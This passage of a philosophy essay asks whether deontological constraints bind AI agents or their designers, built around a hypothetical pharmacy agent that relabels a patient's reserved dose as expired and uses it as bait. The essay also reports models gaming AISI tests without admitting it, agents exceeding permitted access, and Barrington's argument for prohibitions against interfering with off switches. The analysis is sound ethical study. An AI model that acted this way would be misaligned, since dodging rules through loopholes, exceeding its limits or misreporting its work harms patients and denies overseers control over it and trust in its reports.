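Huemer objects that the number of victims then seems to matter too little. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it took. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10 percent chance that they are all innocent and a 90 percent chance that they are all combatants. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If no individual may face more than a 10 percent risk, the soldier may not shoot the brother, but he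 may destroy the city.

That is absurd. A defender could add a separate rule against killing many people, whoever they are, but counting unidentified victims brings back the combined risk that the individual version was supposed to avoid. The objection is weaker in the pharmacy case, because the designers expect a few deaths and are trying to prevent them, whereas the soldier with the missile sets out to kill a million people.

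This difference suggests that a constraint might concern intentions instead of risks. Many deontologists hold that we may never intentionally harm an innocent person but may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect. Huemer replies that the problem remains, because people sometimes intentionally harm someone who may or may not be innocent, and the constraint still has to account for that probability. For the designers, a constraint on intentions is too easy to satisfy. They do not intend any patient to lose her medicine, but neither would a company that skipped every test. The constraint covers designers who deliberately program an agent to sacrifice patients, but we would still need a rule about risk for learned behaviour.

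Tarsney defends thresholds with a principle from decision theory. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. With a fair coin, a ticket that pays two dollars for tails dominates one that pays a dollar for heads. Tarsney applies this to someone who wants to watch a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. He assumes that keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and that breaking one is worse than any disappointment. Helping the friend then dominates watching the game if the probability that the promise was made is at least one half. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, but one half is far too high for killing. Tarsney presents it as a minimum requirement, which deontologists could make stricter for more serious constraints.

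Tarsney also answers the problem of the two skiers by arguing that a constraint applies to one choice at a time. A deontologist would not tell a lie now even to stop herself from telling five later, so she has no reason to add up her risks across separate choices. Shooting both skiers with one bullet still counts as two choices, provided you could have shot either of them alone. But if you can only hit both or neither, you have a single choice, and the combined risk counts. Tarsney admits it is extremely counterintuitive that the permission to shoot both skiers depends on whether you could have shot them separately.

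The designers seem to be in this awkward position. Unlike a pharmacist, who decides about each dose separately, they release the agent for all five million decisions or for none. If the agent's acts count as theirs, their single choice carries a 99.3 percent risk of breaking the constraint, far above even Tarsney's threshold. Tarsney suggests counting choices by what a person can independently control, so if the designers added a switch that let them turn the agent off for any individual patient, they would face many choices with a tiny risk each. Releasing the agent would then be permissible even if they never touched the switch, which cannot be right.

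Tarsney answers the puzzle in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* by holding that a person may not break a rule once even to prevent her own later violations. This answer is also difficult to apply to software. Suppose an update would stop five copies of the agent from taking doses but cause a sixth copy to take one. If the copies' acts belong to the designers, Tarsney's principle seems to forbid the update, since the designers would be taking one dose to stop themselves from taking five. Yet updates often replace several faults with a smaller one, and it is hard to believe morality forbids this.

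Huemer's own solution is to give up absoluteness. If the reason against taking a dose has a large but finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of taking one has the weight *p* × *W*. Suppose one wrongly taken dose counts as heavily as losing twenty patients the agent could have saved. The five takings the designers should expect then count as heavily as losing a hundred patients. If the alternative involves no takings, they may release the agent only if it will save more than a hundred people who would otherwise die. This is still a constraint, because nobody may take one dose to save five people, but it works for any number of decisions.

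Tarsney thinks such a theory gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. The size of this concession depends on how many deontologists are absolutists. He reports that Aboodi and colleagues believe hardly any secular deontologists are absolutists today, whereas Huemer cites a fair number who are. For designers, finite weights seem worth the concession, because an absolute rule about combined risks would forbid them to release any agent that makes enough decisions.

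### One pharmacist's stand-in or the designers' policy

Even with finite weights, we must still settle whose decision we are judging, which is known as the moral proxy problem. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, shows that the answer can change what the system ought to do. A system that stands in for a "low-level" agent, such as its user or the person whose job it took over, may have to decide differently from one that stands in for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who controls many systems' decisions at once.

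In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre has to choose which of two accidents to send a team to. At one, the team is certain to save one person. At the other, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and a 50 percent chance of saving nobody. The risky rescue saves 1.5 people on average, but she thinks many human coordinators would choose the certain one, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

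Suppose a designer must settle a hundred such choices in advance, all in the same way. Always choosing the certain option saves a hundred people, while always taking the risk saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than a hundred. Caution now looks unreasonable, even though it was reasonable in a single case.

Thoma's other main example concerns a self-driving car. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing one person, and if it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of killing two. Many drivers would stay in the lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, however, staying kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only about a 0.7 percent chance of killing more than 250.

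Repetition makes the better average result almost certain, so Thoma thinks that designers who look at the total should not be cautious about individual cases. But in Jackson and Smith's argument, repetition also makes the agent almost certain to break an absolute constraint at least once, so the same designers would have to be more cautious than any individual pharmacist.

Thoma assumes that the cases are independent, but they may not be when copies of a single AI agent handle them. If all hundred risky rescues depended on the same unknown fact, always taking the risk would give a 50 percent chance of saving three hundred people and a 50 percent chance of saving nobody. A designer could reasonably prefer a hundred certain rescues to that gamble, just as a coordinator could prefer one certain rescue to a single risky one. Repetition makes caution unreasonable only if the failures do not all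 happen together.

The choice of perspective could also threaten the constraint itself. Suppose the designers can release either an agent that never touches reserved doses or one that takes a patient's dose whenever this saves five others. If you know that you will be one of the six patients, but not which one, you have a five in six chance of dying with the first agent and a one in six chance with the second. Releasing the second agent therefore seems better for everyone in advance, even though a pharmacist who faced the six patients would still be forbidden to take the dose.

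Thoma's examples do not settle this case, because she stipulates that the options are equal in every other morally relevant way. Deciding about many cases at once also does not seem to remove a constraint. For example, a policy of occasionally killing a healthy hospital visitor and using the organs to save five patients might improve everyone's chance of survival, before anyone knows who will be killed, but it would still be wrong for hospital managers to adopt it.

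The policy perspective is more appropriate for unwanted failures. If two agents are alike except that one will wrongly take five doses and the other fifteen, the designers should release the one that takes five. They are not sacrificing anybody by making this comparison. So designers may count expected violations when they choose between imperfect systems, but they may not build a system that violates the constraint whenever doing so would have a better expected outcome.

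Thoma thinks the moral proxy problem also makes it harder to say that users and designers share responsibility. It seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a choice that makes sense only as part of a policy, and equally unfair to hold designers responsible for a high total number of deaths if they built the system to be as cautious as its users wanted. Anyone we hold responsible has some claim to have the decision considered from their perspective, and sometimes we cannot satisfy all these claims.

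Thoma does not choose one perspective for all cases. Letting users set the agent's attitude to risk respects reasonable disagreement, but will almost certainly lead to worse results overall. Giving the choice to designers or regulators avoids this, but it lets companies or governments control decisions that individuals used to make for themselves. When designers act for users whose attitudes to risk they do not know, she finds it attractive for them to adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

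In the pharmacy, a hospital might fairly decide how readily the agent should wake a doctor at night. But the hospital should not have a setting that lets the agent use reserved doses, because the sixth patient's claim to her medicine does not depend on how much risk the hospital is willing to take.

Suppose, finally, that the designers follow a sensible rule about risk. They choose the agent with the fewest expected violations, keep the risk low for the patients in the worst position, and forbid the agent to use reserved doses. The agent relabels the sixth patient's dose and takes it anyway. If the act was theirs, the designers infringed the constraint blamelessly, like the nurse with the mislabelled bottle. If it was not, they infringed nothing, because no rule that applied to them covered the act that killed her. They had also met her claim on them to keep her risk low.

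## Whether constraints can bind the AI itself

If the designers kept every rule that applied to them and the agent still took the sixth patient's dose, the agent itself might have broken the constraint, but only if it can have obligations. To decide where it falls between a storm, which has no obligations, and an adult pharmacist, who has many, we need to know what abilities a being must have before it has an obligation, and whether it needs more than those before anyone can fittingly blame it.

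### Following a rule and having an obligation

Three claims about an AI system are easy to confuse: that it follows a rule, that somebody built it to follow the rule, and that it has an obligation to follow the rule. A drug cabinet that opens only for a matching prescription follows the rule against taking another patient's medicine because its makers built it to, but it has no obligation. A thief has an obligation not to steal medicine, although he doesn't follow the rule and nobody built him to. An AI agent might also follow a rule that nobody built into it, for example if it left every reserved dose alone only because its hospital never ran short.

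A constraint in an AI system's constitution shows what the designers tried to build. Even if the system complied perfectly, that would not show that it owed the patients anything.

*Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) relies on this distinction. Immanuel Kant held that you should act only on a maxim, or personal principle, that you could also will as a universal law. He had in mind beings with free will who can act out of respect for morality, and Sanwoolu agrees that AI systems are not such beings. But a child can learn to tell the truth by copying her parents, before she understands why honesty matters. Similarly, Sanwoolu thinks a system could apply Kant's test without being a moral agent, so it would be morally constrained but not morally accountable.

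Choosing which maxim to test is difficult. Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini model about Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini described Harry's maxim as baking this way even though it wasted energy, and rejected it. Asked for other possible maxims, Gemini suggested that Harry might be using the oven because he could not afford a better one, and called this case trickier. Sanwoolu takes such answers as a sign that language models can pick out morally relevant facts. But the pharmacy agent could have described its plan as leaving expired stock where thieves would find it. That maxim might well pass Kant's test, so the test protects the sixth patient only if the agent describes her dose honestly.

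Even if designers solved this problem, they would only have a better way to build a system that follows constraints.

### The argument that obligation requires blame

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill says that when we call an act wrong, we imply that the person ought to be punished for it by the law, other people's opinion or his own conscience. Other people may demand that he do his duty "as one exacts a debt". They may have good reasons not to insist, but he could not complain if they did. Mill thinks this distinguishes duties from things we merely wish people would do, such as being unusually generous.

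Darwall (2007) develops this idea in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could whimper, and he might move because your pain is bad and he can end it. Anyone else who could end it would have the same reason. Or you could tell him to get off, claiming the authority to demand this of him. If he accepts your authority, he also accepts that you may complain if he stays. Darwall calls the reason your demand gives him second-personal, and thinks moral obligations depend on the authority members of a moral community have to make such demands of one another.

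Darwall also imagines someone who never steps on people's feet and puts the rule against it above everything else, but denies that anyone has the authority to demand this of him. This person respects the rule but not the people whose feet he avoids. Darwall argues that such a person cannot consistently think he has a moral obligation, because it is "conceptually impossible" to have one without being responsible to someone for meeting it.

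Darwall (2017), in *What Are Moral Reasons?*, holds that an act is wrong if and only if it is of a kind that would be blameworthy if the agent did it without an adequate excuse. He supports this by imagining two philosophers who agree that the balance of moral reasons always favours doing the most good. One thinks it is always wrong to do less, while the other thinks a person may do less if doing the most good would require a very great sacrifice from her. Since they agree about the reasons, Darwall thinks their disagreement is about whether someone who does less without an excuse is to blame.

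The example shows that an obligation is more than a strong moral reason, but it shows less clearly that the added element is blame. The two philosophers might disagree only about whether doing the most good is optional. Darwall could reply that we still need to explain what makes an act optional, and that blame explains it.

Darwall is writing about people, but his principle supports an argument about AI:

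1. A constraint binds an agent only if the agent would be blameworthy for breaking it without an excuse.
2. Blame makes a demand, so it is fitting only if its target can recognise the demand as legitimate and hold itself to it.
3. No current AI system can do this.
4. So no constraint binds any current AI system.

*AI and the Second Person Standpoint*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the idea behind the second step, which is that attitudes such as resentment presuppose that the other party can understand and respond to moral demands.

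A responsibility gap does not by itself establish the conclusion. The nurse with the mislabelled bottle was not blameworthy, but on Darwall's account she still did something wrong, because she would have been to blame if she had known what was in the bottle. If being a machine counted as an excuse, the agent's act could also be wrong even though nobody could blame the agent, but by the same reasoning a falling tree could do wrong. Philosophers usually avoid this result by distinguishing excuses from exemptions. A being with an excuse could be to blame on another occasion, whereas an exempt being, such as a baby, cannot respond to blame. The argument therefore works only if the agent is exempt, which is much harder to show than that it had an excuse for the sixth patient's death.

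Sparrow argues that a machine cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer. Darwall's principle does not clearly require suffering. To blame a wrongdoer is to demand that he hold himself accountable by feeling guilty. Guilt usually hurts, but recognizing that one has done wrong may matter more than the pain. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* asks whether accountability presupposes consciousness. If it does, a machine without experiences cannot be held accountable, however well it reasons.

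Suppose the sixth patient messages the pharmacy agent to say that the dose is hers. The agent might treat this like the whimper, as information about a complaint that could lower its score, or it might treat it as a claim it has to respect. It could leave the dose alone in either case. On Darwall's account, it could owe her the dose only if it could treat her message as a claim.

### Obligation without blame

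Some people seem to have obligations even though it is doubtful that they are fitting targets of blame. A man might know that killing is forbidden and be able to refrain easily, but never have been able to feel guilt or see why other people's demands should matter to him. Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to blame such a man, but it is hard to believe that he is morally free to kill. Darwall could answer that the man is to blame after all, or that he has no duty to refrain, though we may stop him as we would stop a dangerous animal. The second answer is difficult to accept, because the man seems to wrong his victims. If he does have a duty, understanding a rule and being able to act on it may be enough for a being to be bound by it.

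Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require much less of an agent. It must respond to its surroundings, be able to change its state without a stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which we describe it. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any action violates it. On their account, an agent does not need free will or mental states. It can be accountable, meaning that it is the source of a good or evil action, without being responsible.

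If we describe the pharmacy agent only as a fixed set of weights, it cannot change its own rules and is not an agent. If we include its notes, it can change its rules by rewriting the instructions it acts on. We might set the threshold at zero patients' doses taken, which the agent violated when it took the sixth patient's. This threshold resembles a constraint because it applies to the agent's own actions, so taking one dose to stop five thefts would still make the agent evil.

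Floridi and Sanders offer a way to judge a machine's actions without asking about its mind, which may help us decide what to repair or remove. On their account, a spam filter that retrains itself every night seems to qualify as a moral agent, and it would be evil if it deleted one vital email. We can say that the filter performed badly, but this does not mean it had an obligation to do better. An obligation has to be something the agent could recognise and act on.

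The philosopher Christian List sets a higher standard in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), where he compares AI systems with corporations, which are also nonhuman agents. For List, a moral agent must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgments. To be responsible for a particular act, it also needs the relevant knowledge and control. A system could therefore be a moral agent, and presumably have obligations, without being responsible for a harm it could not have known about. But it would be responsible for other acts when it did have knowledge and control, so List's account does not describe a being that has obligations but can never be blameworthy.

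The pharmacy agent would meet List's condition for moral agency if it could judge that using a patient's dose as bait is wrong and leave the dose alone for that reason. A language model can easily write out that judgment, but it is harder to show that the judgment, or the internal state behind it, controls what the model does.

### Letting practices decide

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe suggest that philosophers stop debating the conditions for moral agency and ask instead how far machines should take part in practices where we normally assume the participants are responsible. In the pharmacy, we might ask whether the agent should sign for controlled drugs or make promises to patients, and what would happen to patients if it did.

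People seem willing to include machines in at least some of these practices, but that does not give the machines the abilities the practices assume. The philosopher Zac Cogley, writing in The Gradient, describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and falsely told players they had found too few items to win. Many of them argued with it, and 65 percent later held it accountable to some degree, but nobody held a vending machine accountable. The experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the players were demanding an answer from a machine that could not have given one by itself.

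*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes that societies confer obligations on AI systems when this is useful, without first deciding whether the systems are conscious or rational. Its precedent is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship that has caused damage and sell it to pay the victims when the owners are hiding abroad. An AI agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner died, and a court could seize its funds in the same way.

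This is a good way to get compensation, but the captain, not the ship, had the duty to steer away from the pier. A constraint is also supposed to protect the sixth patient whether or not her society has given the agent an obligation. A pragmatist can reply that societies made human obligations too, so this objection will persuade only people who think some acts are wrong whatever a society decides.

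### Whether sampling is choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible because they cannot make commitments. To make a commitment, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it. A thermometer's reading, by contrast, is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and when the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. The agent must also be able to regard its actions as its own. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and in most uses the software then samples one, which means selecting it at random according to those probabilities. Sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt, but Keshet points out that this random variation is not the same as choice.

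That is right, but it does not show that models cannot choose. Engineers can turn the randomness off and always take the most probable token, so Keshet's argument has to work without relying on randomness. It then depends on the claim that a system that works by statistical patterns does not respond to reasons. But a description of a pharmacist's brain cells would not mention reasons either, and we do not conclude from this that she does not respond to them.

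Keshet also says that training does not use sampling. This is true of pre-training but not of reinforcement learning, in which the pharmacy agent would probably have learned from the results of its own attempts. Describing the agent as a pure text predictor is therefore out of date, though this does not prove that it understands anything.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is an internal state that plays the right causal role. Keshet replies that a system can match a person's inputs and outputs even if its states mean nothing to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between the inputs and the outputs, so the reply does not answer them. A more promising point is that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Researchers could test this, though Keshet does not.

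Keshet concludes that responsibility remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions. This doesn't follow, since perhaps nobody is responsible. It also doesn't follow that models have no obligations, unless we accept a principle like Darwall's that connects obligation with responsibility.

### Machine guilt

Cogley argues that engineers could one day build a robot that deserves blame. A robot that works among people will make mistakes that its designers did not expect, so it needs to learn from criticism. He proposes giving it "machine guilt", a state that represents an act as wrong and how serious the wrong was, and makes the robot revise how it evaluates such acts. The robot would not have to be conscious or find this state unpleasant.

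Blame marks an act as wrong and asks the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot with machine guilt could respond to both, so Cogley thinks it would deserve blame within the area engineers trained it for. We could also disable or destroy it in a way that expresses condemnation. He admits that this might not strictly be punishment, since punishment has to harm, but he thinks it could serve the same good purposes. He also allows that engineers might build robots that revise their behaviour as soon as someone tells them they did wrong, and so would not need punishment.

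If Cogley is right, Darwall's principle would no longer exclude such a robot. But Cogley's definition of machine guilt is too easy to satisfy. A spam filter can register a misfiled message as an error, give serious errors more weight and adjust its settings. Even if its makers added a message admitting the mistake, the filter would not be a fitting target of blame, because it does not understand why the lost email mattered to anyone. Cogley might also require the robot to understand why its errors matter to people, but then machine guilt would be much harder to build.

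### What current language models can do

Language models are much better candidates for being bound by constraints than a spam filter is. They can explain why a lost email or a stolen dose matters to someone and apply that explanation to new cases. But it is unclear whether such explanations govern their behaviour.

The evidence on how AI systems respond to reasons is mixed. GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in AISI's simulated network, which suggests that it had registered a limit, but it did not reliably keep to that limit. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents seem to have responded much more to reasons to think they would pass their test than to the fact that the computers belonged to somebody else.

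Models' values can also be unstable, as Betley and colleagues found when training on flawed code made GPT-4o hostile. People with unstable values still have obligations, so instability alone does not release a machine from obligations. But it does make it harder to say what has the obligation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* requires anything with obligations to be addressable, meaning that others can identify it and hold it to them. In the pharmacy, the thing with the obligation might be the model that many hospitals share, the copy running in this hospital, or that copy together with its notes. If the pharmacist reprimands one copy, the others may learn nothing from it.

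An AI agent can revise its conduct after criticism. If the pharmacist tells it never to use a patient's dose as bait, it can record this in its notes and comply from then on. But another edit to the notes could remove the instruction, and if the developers retrain the model instead, they are the ones revising its conduct. Accounts that require a wrongdoer to acknowledge fault also face a problem, because the models that AISI caught cheating did not reliably admit it.

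A better test would be whether an agent applies a criticism to a new case when it has no reason to think anyone will check. An agent that understood that the dose belonged to the sixth patient would know that labelling it expired did not change this. The pharmacy agent labelled the dose expired and took it, as if the rule were only an obstacle. But people who exploit loopholes also treat rules as obstacles, and they still have obligations. The agent's conduct shows that it did not respect the patient's claim, but not that it was unable to respect it.

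It would be premature to say on this evidence that constraints bind current models. The case is weak on Darwall's account, because there is little sign that these models recognise anyone's authority to make demands of them. The question is more open on List's account, under which a model that reliably acted on its own moral judgments could be bound by constraints even if it felt nothing.

### Whether the designers would still have obligations

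Even if the constraint binds the agent, it would still bind the designers, because the same constraint can bind more than one party. If a general orders a soldier to shoot a prisoner, both break the constraint against killing. Designers who deliberately trained the agent to take patients' doses would be in the general's position. Cogley also accepts that programmers or commanders who acted wrongly could be responsible along with the robot.

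The careful designers have a better claim to be released from the constraint against taking the dose. If the agent were strongly autonomous in Köhler's sense, the designers would not have taken the dose. They would still have had their own duties in training, testing and releasing the agent, just as a hospital must check the pharmacists it hires even though each pharmacist has her own duty not to steal.

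If an agent has obligations, its designers might also acquire new ones. If the hospital ordered the agent to take a patient's dose, it would have a duty to refuse. Designers who trained it to obey every order would be training it to violate its own duties, much as a father does when he teaches his son to steal. If the agent had no obligations, the same training could still endanger patients, but it would not corrupt a moral agent.

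A company also could not escape liability just by declaring that its product has obligations. Arresting a ship is effective because the ship is valuable and the court can sell it. If the pharmacy agent had no money of its own, the sixth patient's family would still have to seek compensation from the company or the hospital.

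## Whether the constraints then bind no one

If taking the sixth patient's dose was not the designers' act, and the agent that took it has no obligations, then the constraint against using one patient's medicine to save others seems to have applied to nobody. Her death would be like a death from lightning, which is terrible for the victim but breaks no moral rule.

This conclusion holds only if nobody else can be said to have violated the constraints. If the agent's acts count as the hospital's, the hospital infringed the constraint, perhaps blamelessly. The thieves who took the bait certainly violated a constraint against stealing. But a human pharmacist who laid the bait would also have wronged the sixth patient, whatever the thieves did. When the agent lays the bait instead, there may be nobody who committed that second wrong.

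A plan makes a harm a violation only if the planner can have obligations, so the agent can be compared to lightning even though it had a plan. Macaques at a temple in Bali steal tourists' glasses and phones and hand them back in exchange for food. If a macaque took a diabetic's insulin and she died before anyone could trade food for it, the macaque's plan would have used something she needed to live, but the macaque would have violated no constraint, because macaques can't have obligations.

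If lightning were about to strike either one patient's dose or five patients' doses, we should hope it would strike the one. If the agent is like lightning, a person watching it on a screen should hope it sacrifices the sixth patient. Many people would hope it doesn't, just as they want Woollard's self-driving car to stop for the trapped pedestrian. Either they are mistaken, or the constraint still applies to something.

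### Explanations based on the agent

Some explanations of constraints appeal to the agent's special responsibility for her own acts. Others, such as Steuwer's, appeal to her relation to her would-be victims. Both apply only to those who can have responsibilities. If the pharmacy agent cannot have any, they imply that it violated no constraint. They still apply to the designers, who made patients depend on the pharmacy agent, but these designers did what their relation to the patients required.

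The better explanation, according to the post in Philosophy News, centres on the victim. The post cites Tom Dougherty's proposal that each of us should ensure that *no one* kills in order to prevent more killings by others. Everyone shares this aim, so an onlooker should hope that a human pharmacist leaves the dose alone.

"No one" normally refers to people. We could extend it to machines, which would fit what many people hope about Woollard's car, but then we would need to explain why it doesn't also cover animals. If a macaque stole one person's insulin and this saved five others, it would be strange to wish on moral grounds that the macaque had left it alone. People's hopes about the car may be better explained by their expectation that somebody designed it to behave as it does.

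### Whether a falling man violates a right

The sixth patient had a right to her medicine, and the machine deprived her of it just as a person would have, which might suggest that the machine violated her right. Judith Jarvis Thomson and Michael Otsuka disagreed about a similar question in their writing on self-defence in the 1990s.

In Thomson's example, a villain pushes a man off a cliff towards you as you lie on your deck. If the man lands on you, your body will break his fall, so he will survive and you will die. You can save yourself only by moving an awning, which would send him to his death. Thomson thinks you may move it because the man will violate your right not to be killed unless you stop him, even though he is not at fault and is not even doing anything.

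Otsuka replies that a falling man no more violates a right than a falling stone does, because the man is not exercising his agency. Otsuka concludes that killing him is as hard to justify as killing a bystander to save yourself.

Otsuka seems right that the falling man does not violate your right not to be killed, even if you may move the awning for some other reason. That right is a claim on how other people behave, and the man is not behaving in any way. Thomson could answer that the man, unlike a stone, has a duty not to kill you because he is a person, but his being a person makes no difference to how he falls.

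The pharmacy agent does something but has no duties, which is almost the reverse of the falling man, who has duties but does nothing. Thomson's view therefore does not identify anyone or anything that violates the sixth patient's rights, unless things without duties can violate rights, in which case stones could too. Otsuka's view identifies a violator only if the agency he requires is so basic that a macaque has it.

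However, a right can bind people even if nobody has violated it. If the wind blows a banknote out of your hand and into your neighbour's garden, nobody has violated your right to the money, but your neighbour still has to give it back. Suppose that a pharmacist finds the sixth patient's dose where the agent left it for the thieves. If she returns it, the thieves will take the other five doses. But the five patients had no claim to the sixth patient's medicine before the agent moved it, and moving it did not give them one. If the pharmacist leaves the dose there to save them, she is herself using the sixth patient's medicine as bait.

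A critic could say that the pharmacist would only be allowing a harm if she left the dose where it was, and that constraints are mainly about doing harm. This reply would be weaker for her than for a passing visitor, because she is in charge of the medicine. So even if the agent violated no constraint when it moved the dose, the sixth patient's right could still bind the people who might return it.

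### Whether robots should do the wrong thing

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves agree that constraints do not apply to robots, and they draw a surprising conclusion from this in their chapter "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" (2017). Their argument has four main steps:

1. Robots are not conscious, so they are not moral agents and constraints do not apply to them.
2. Robots should therefore act as consequentialists would, even if consequentialism is false for people.
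3. People are moral agents, so it may still be wrong for them to create such robots.
4. Uncertainty about what a robot will face, and about which moral theory is true, can change what people may create.

If the first two steps are right, the agent did what it should have done when it gave up one patient to save five, and the designers who forbade it to use reserved doses were trying to make it do the wrong thing. But it is unclear what "should" means here. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* objects that it is misleading to talk about what today's autonomous systems ought to do, because they have no moral duties of any kind. If constraints do not apply to the agent because it is not a moral agent, neither does a duty to produce the best results.

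Thomson describes a weaker sense of "ought" in which a toaster ought to toast bread, because a toaster that doesn't is defective. In this sense the agent ought to have left the dose alone, since its designers meant it to. Talbot and his colleagues could instead mean that it is *better* if robots produce the best results, as it is better if lightning strikes one dose instead of five. The second step is plausible on this reading, but it is only about what we should hope for, and we cannot infer from it what designers should build.

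The third step, which The Philosophers' Magazine also reports, is hard to deny, because designers who deliberately program a sacrifice cannot excuse themselves by saying that the machine has no duties. The careful designers did not do this. But if they discovered the habit and kept it because it saved more patients than it killed, they would be choosing it just as deliberately.

To support the fourth step, Talbot and his colleagues suggest that as a harm and a benefit both become less likely, the constraint against risking the harm may weaken faster than the reason to provide the benefit. It might be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01 percent chance of death for a 0.01 percent chance of curing a billion headaches. Designers might then be permitted to program a machine to kill someone to cure a billion headaches, if it had only a 0.01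 percent chance of ever facing that choice. They apply this to self-driving cars, which "will very rarely get into situations where respecting rights and maximizing utility conflict".

*Getting machines to do your dirty work* calls it surprising that probability would affect reasons against harming so differently from reasons to benefit. It also points out that companies sell many machines. If each of 100,000 cars has a 0.01 percent chance of facing such a situation, the chance that none does is only about 0.0045 percent. The same is true of a pharmacy agent in 100,000 hospitals. Talbot and his colleagues could reply that each patient's risk is still tiny. That would be a good reply if the designers were tolerating a rare malfunction, but here they would be planning to sacrifice somebody if the occasion arose.

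Their point about moral theories is more convincing. Designers may be unsure whether a sacrifice they program into a machine counts as a violation. Suppose a violation would be as bad as losing twenty patients, while a death that violates nothing is as bad as losing one. If the designers think there is a probability *c* that the sacrifice is a violation, its expected badness is

20*c* + 1 × (1 − *c*) = 1 + 19*c*.

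This is worse than losing the five patients if *c* is more than about 21 percent. A designer who thinks consequentialism is probably true could therefore still have good reason to build an agent that never takes a patient's dose. The calculation assumes we can compare how much a violation matters in one theory with how much a death matters in another, and there is no agreed way to do this. The calculation is also no use to an absolutist, for whom any chance of a violation would outweigh the five lives.

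### Whether the machine's act needs a justification

The philosopher Johann Frick would object that a programmed machine is a surrogate for a human agent. Under his Decomposition Test, people may adopt a procedure only if they could justify each stage to everyone at the time it occurs, including the stages a machine carries out.

*Getting machines to do your dirty work* tests this with a medical robot. Three unconscious patients have a disease that is about to take one of three equally likely forms. Each form would spare a different patient and kill the other two. The robot can give all three patients, or none of them, a drug that kills the one who would have survived and cures the others. If we already know which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means knowingly killing a healthy patient to save two, and most people would refuse. But if we program the robot to give the drug before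 we know which form the disease will take, we reduce each patient's chance of dying from two thirds to one third, which seems permissible.

The Decomposition Test forbids this, because the robot will later kill a patient and nobody could then justify the killing to that patient. The paper replies that calling a machine's behaviour justified or unjustified is a category mistake, and that we can ask only whether people were justified in programming the machine and in deploying it.

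Frick's main evidence is an imaginary machine that picks ten out of a hundred paralysed children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the rest. He thinks starting this machine is wrong because of what it would later do to the ten. In the paper's version, a button kills ten children at random and doctors then study their bodies, which none of the children objects to. Every stage after the button is easy to justify, but pressing it still seems as wrong as starting the machine. So the wrong lies in the human choice to start the process.

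This is a strong reply, and it applies to the pharmacy case even though the paper discusses only machines that behave as their programmers intend. The designers would have acted wrongly if they had chosen a procedure that would use somebody's dose as bait, but they forbade it. If they were also justified in releasing the agent, and the hospital was justified in using it, the agent cannot have done any further wrong.

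### Safety reasons for strict rules

Designers can have good reasons to build strict rules into a machine that has no obligations. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) defends absolute prohibitions on grounds of safety, setting aside the question of whether any moral rules are absolute.

Suppose an AI system wants to kill millions of innocent people. Either this is one of the extraordinary cases in which we would want it to or, far more likely, the system has gone wrong. Barrington concludes that we should expect a well-written prohibition to improve its behaviour.

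The argument can also work for less extreme acts. Suppose that in one of a million decisions, using a reserved dose would save five patients and kill one, and that in a hundred others the agent would wrongly think so and kill a patient without saving anyone. A strict rule against using reserved doses would lose four lives on balance in the first case and save a hundred in the others. A consequentialist should therefore want the rule too. Even if robots should produce the best results, it does not follow that designers should build robots that weigh one life against another.

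Barrington thinks prohibitions are especially useful for systems that learn. They could guard against failures that appear only outside the simulation, and against dangerous experiments and bad habits if the system keeps learning after release. They could also stop the system from interfering with its own off switch, even if the system would prefer that nobody pressed it.

However, Barrington wants developers to *train* these prohibitions into the system, so a prohibition could fail outside the situations where the system learned it. A locked cabinet that the agent cannot open is more reliable, though it protects only what is inside. Barrington also warns about loopholes. A system forbidden to kill people might make them so miserable that they kill themselves. The pharmacy agent found a simpler loophole when it relabelled the sixth patient's dose as expired stock.

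A prohibition must also cover risk, which Barrington handles by rounding. The system multiplies the probability of each forbidden harm by its seriousness, rounds the total, and chooses the option with the lowest rounded total. It considers ordinary benefits only to break ties. Suppose each wrongly taken dose counts as 1, and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.01. A one-in-a-million risk of taking a dose rounds to zero, so the agent may accept it for the sake of other patients. A 60 percent risk stays at 0.6, and no benefit can justify it if another option rounds to zero. A 0.1 percent chance of taking a thousand patients' doses counts as 1, so the agent cannot ignore it even though the probability is small.

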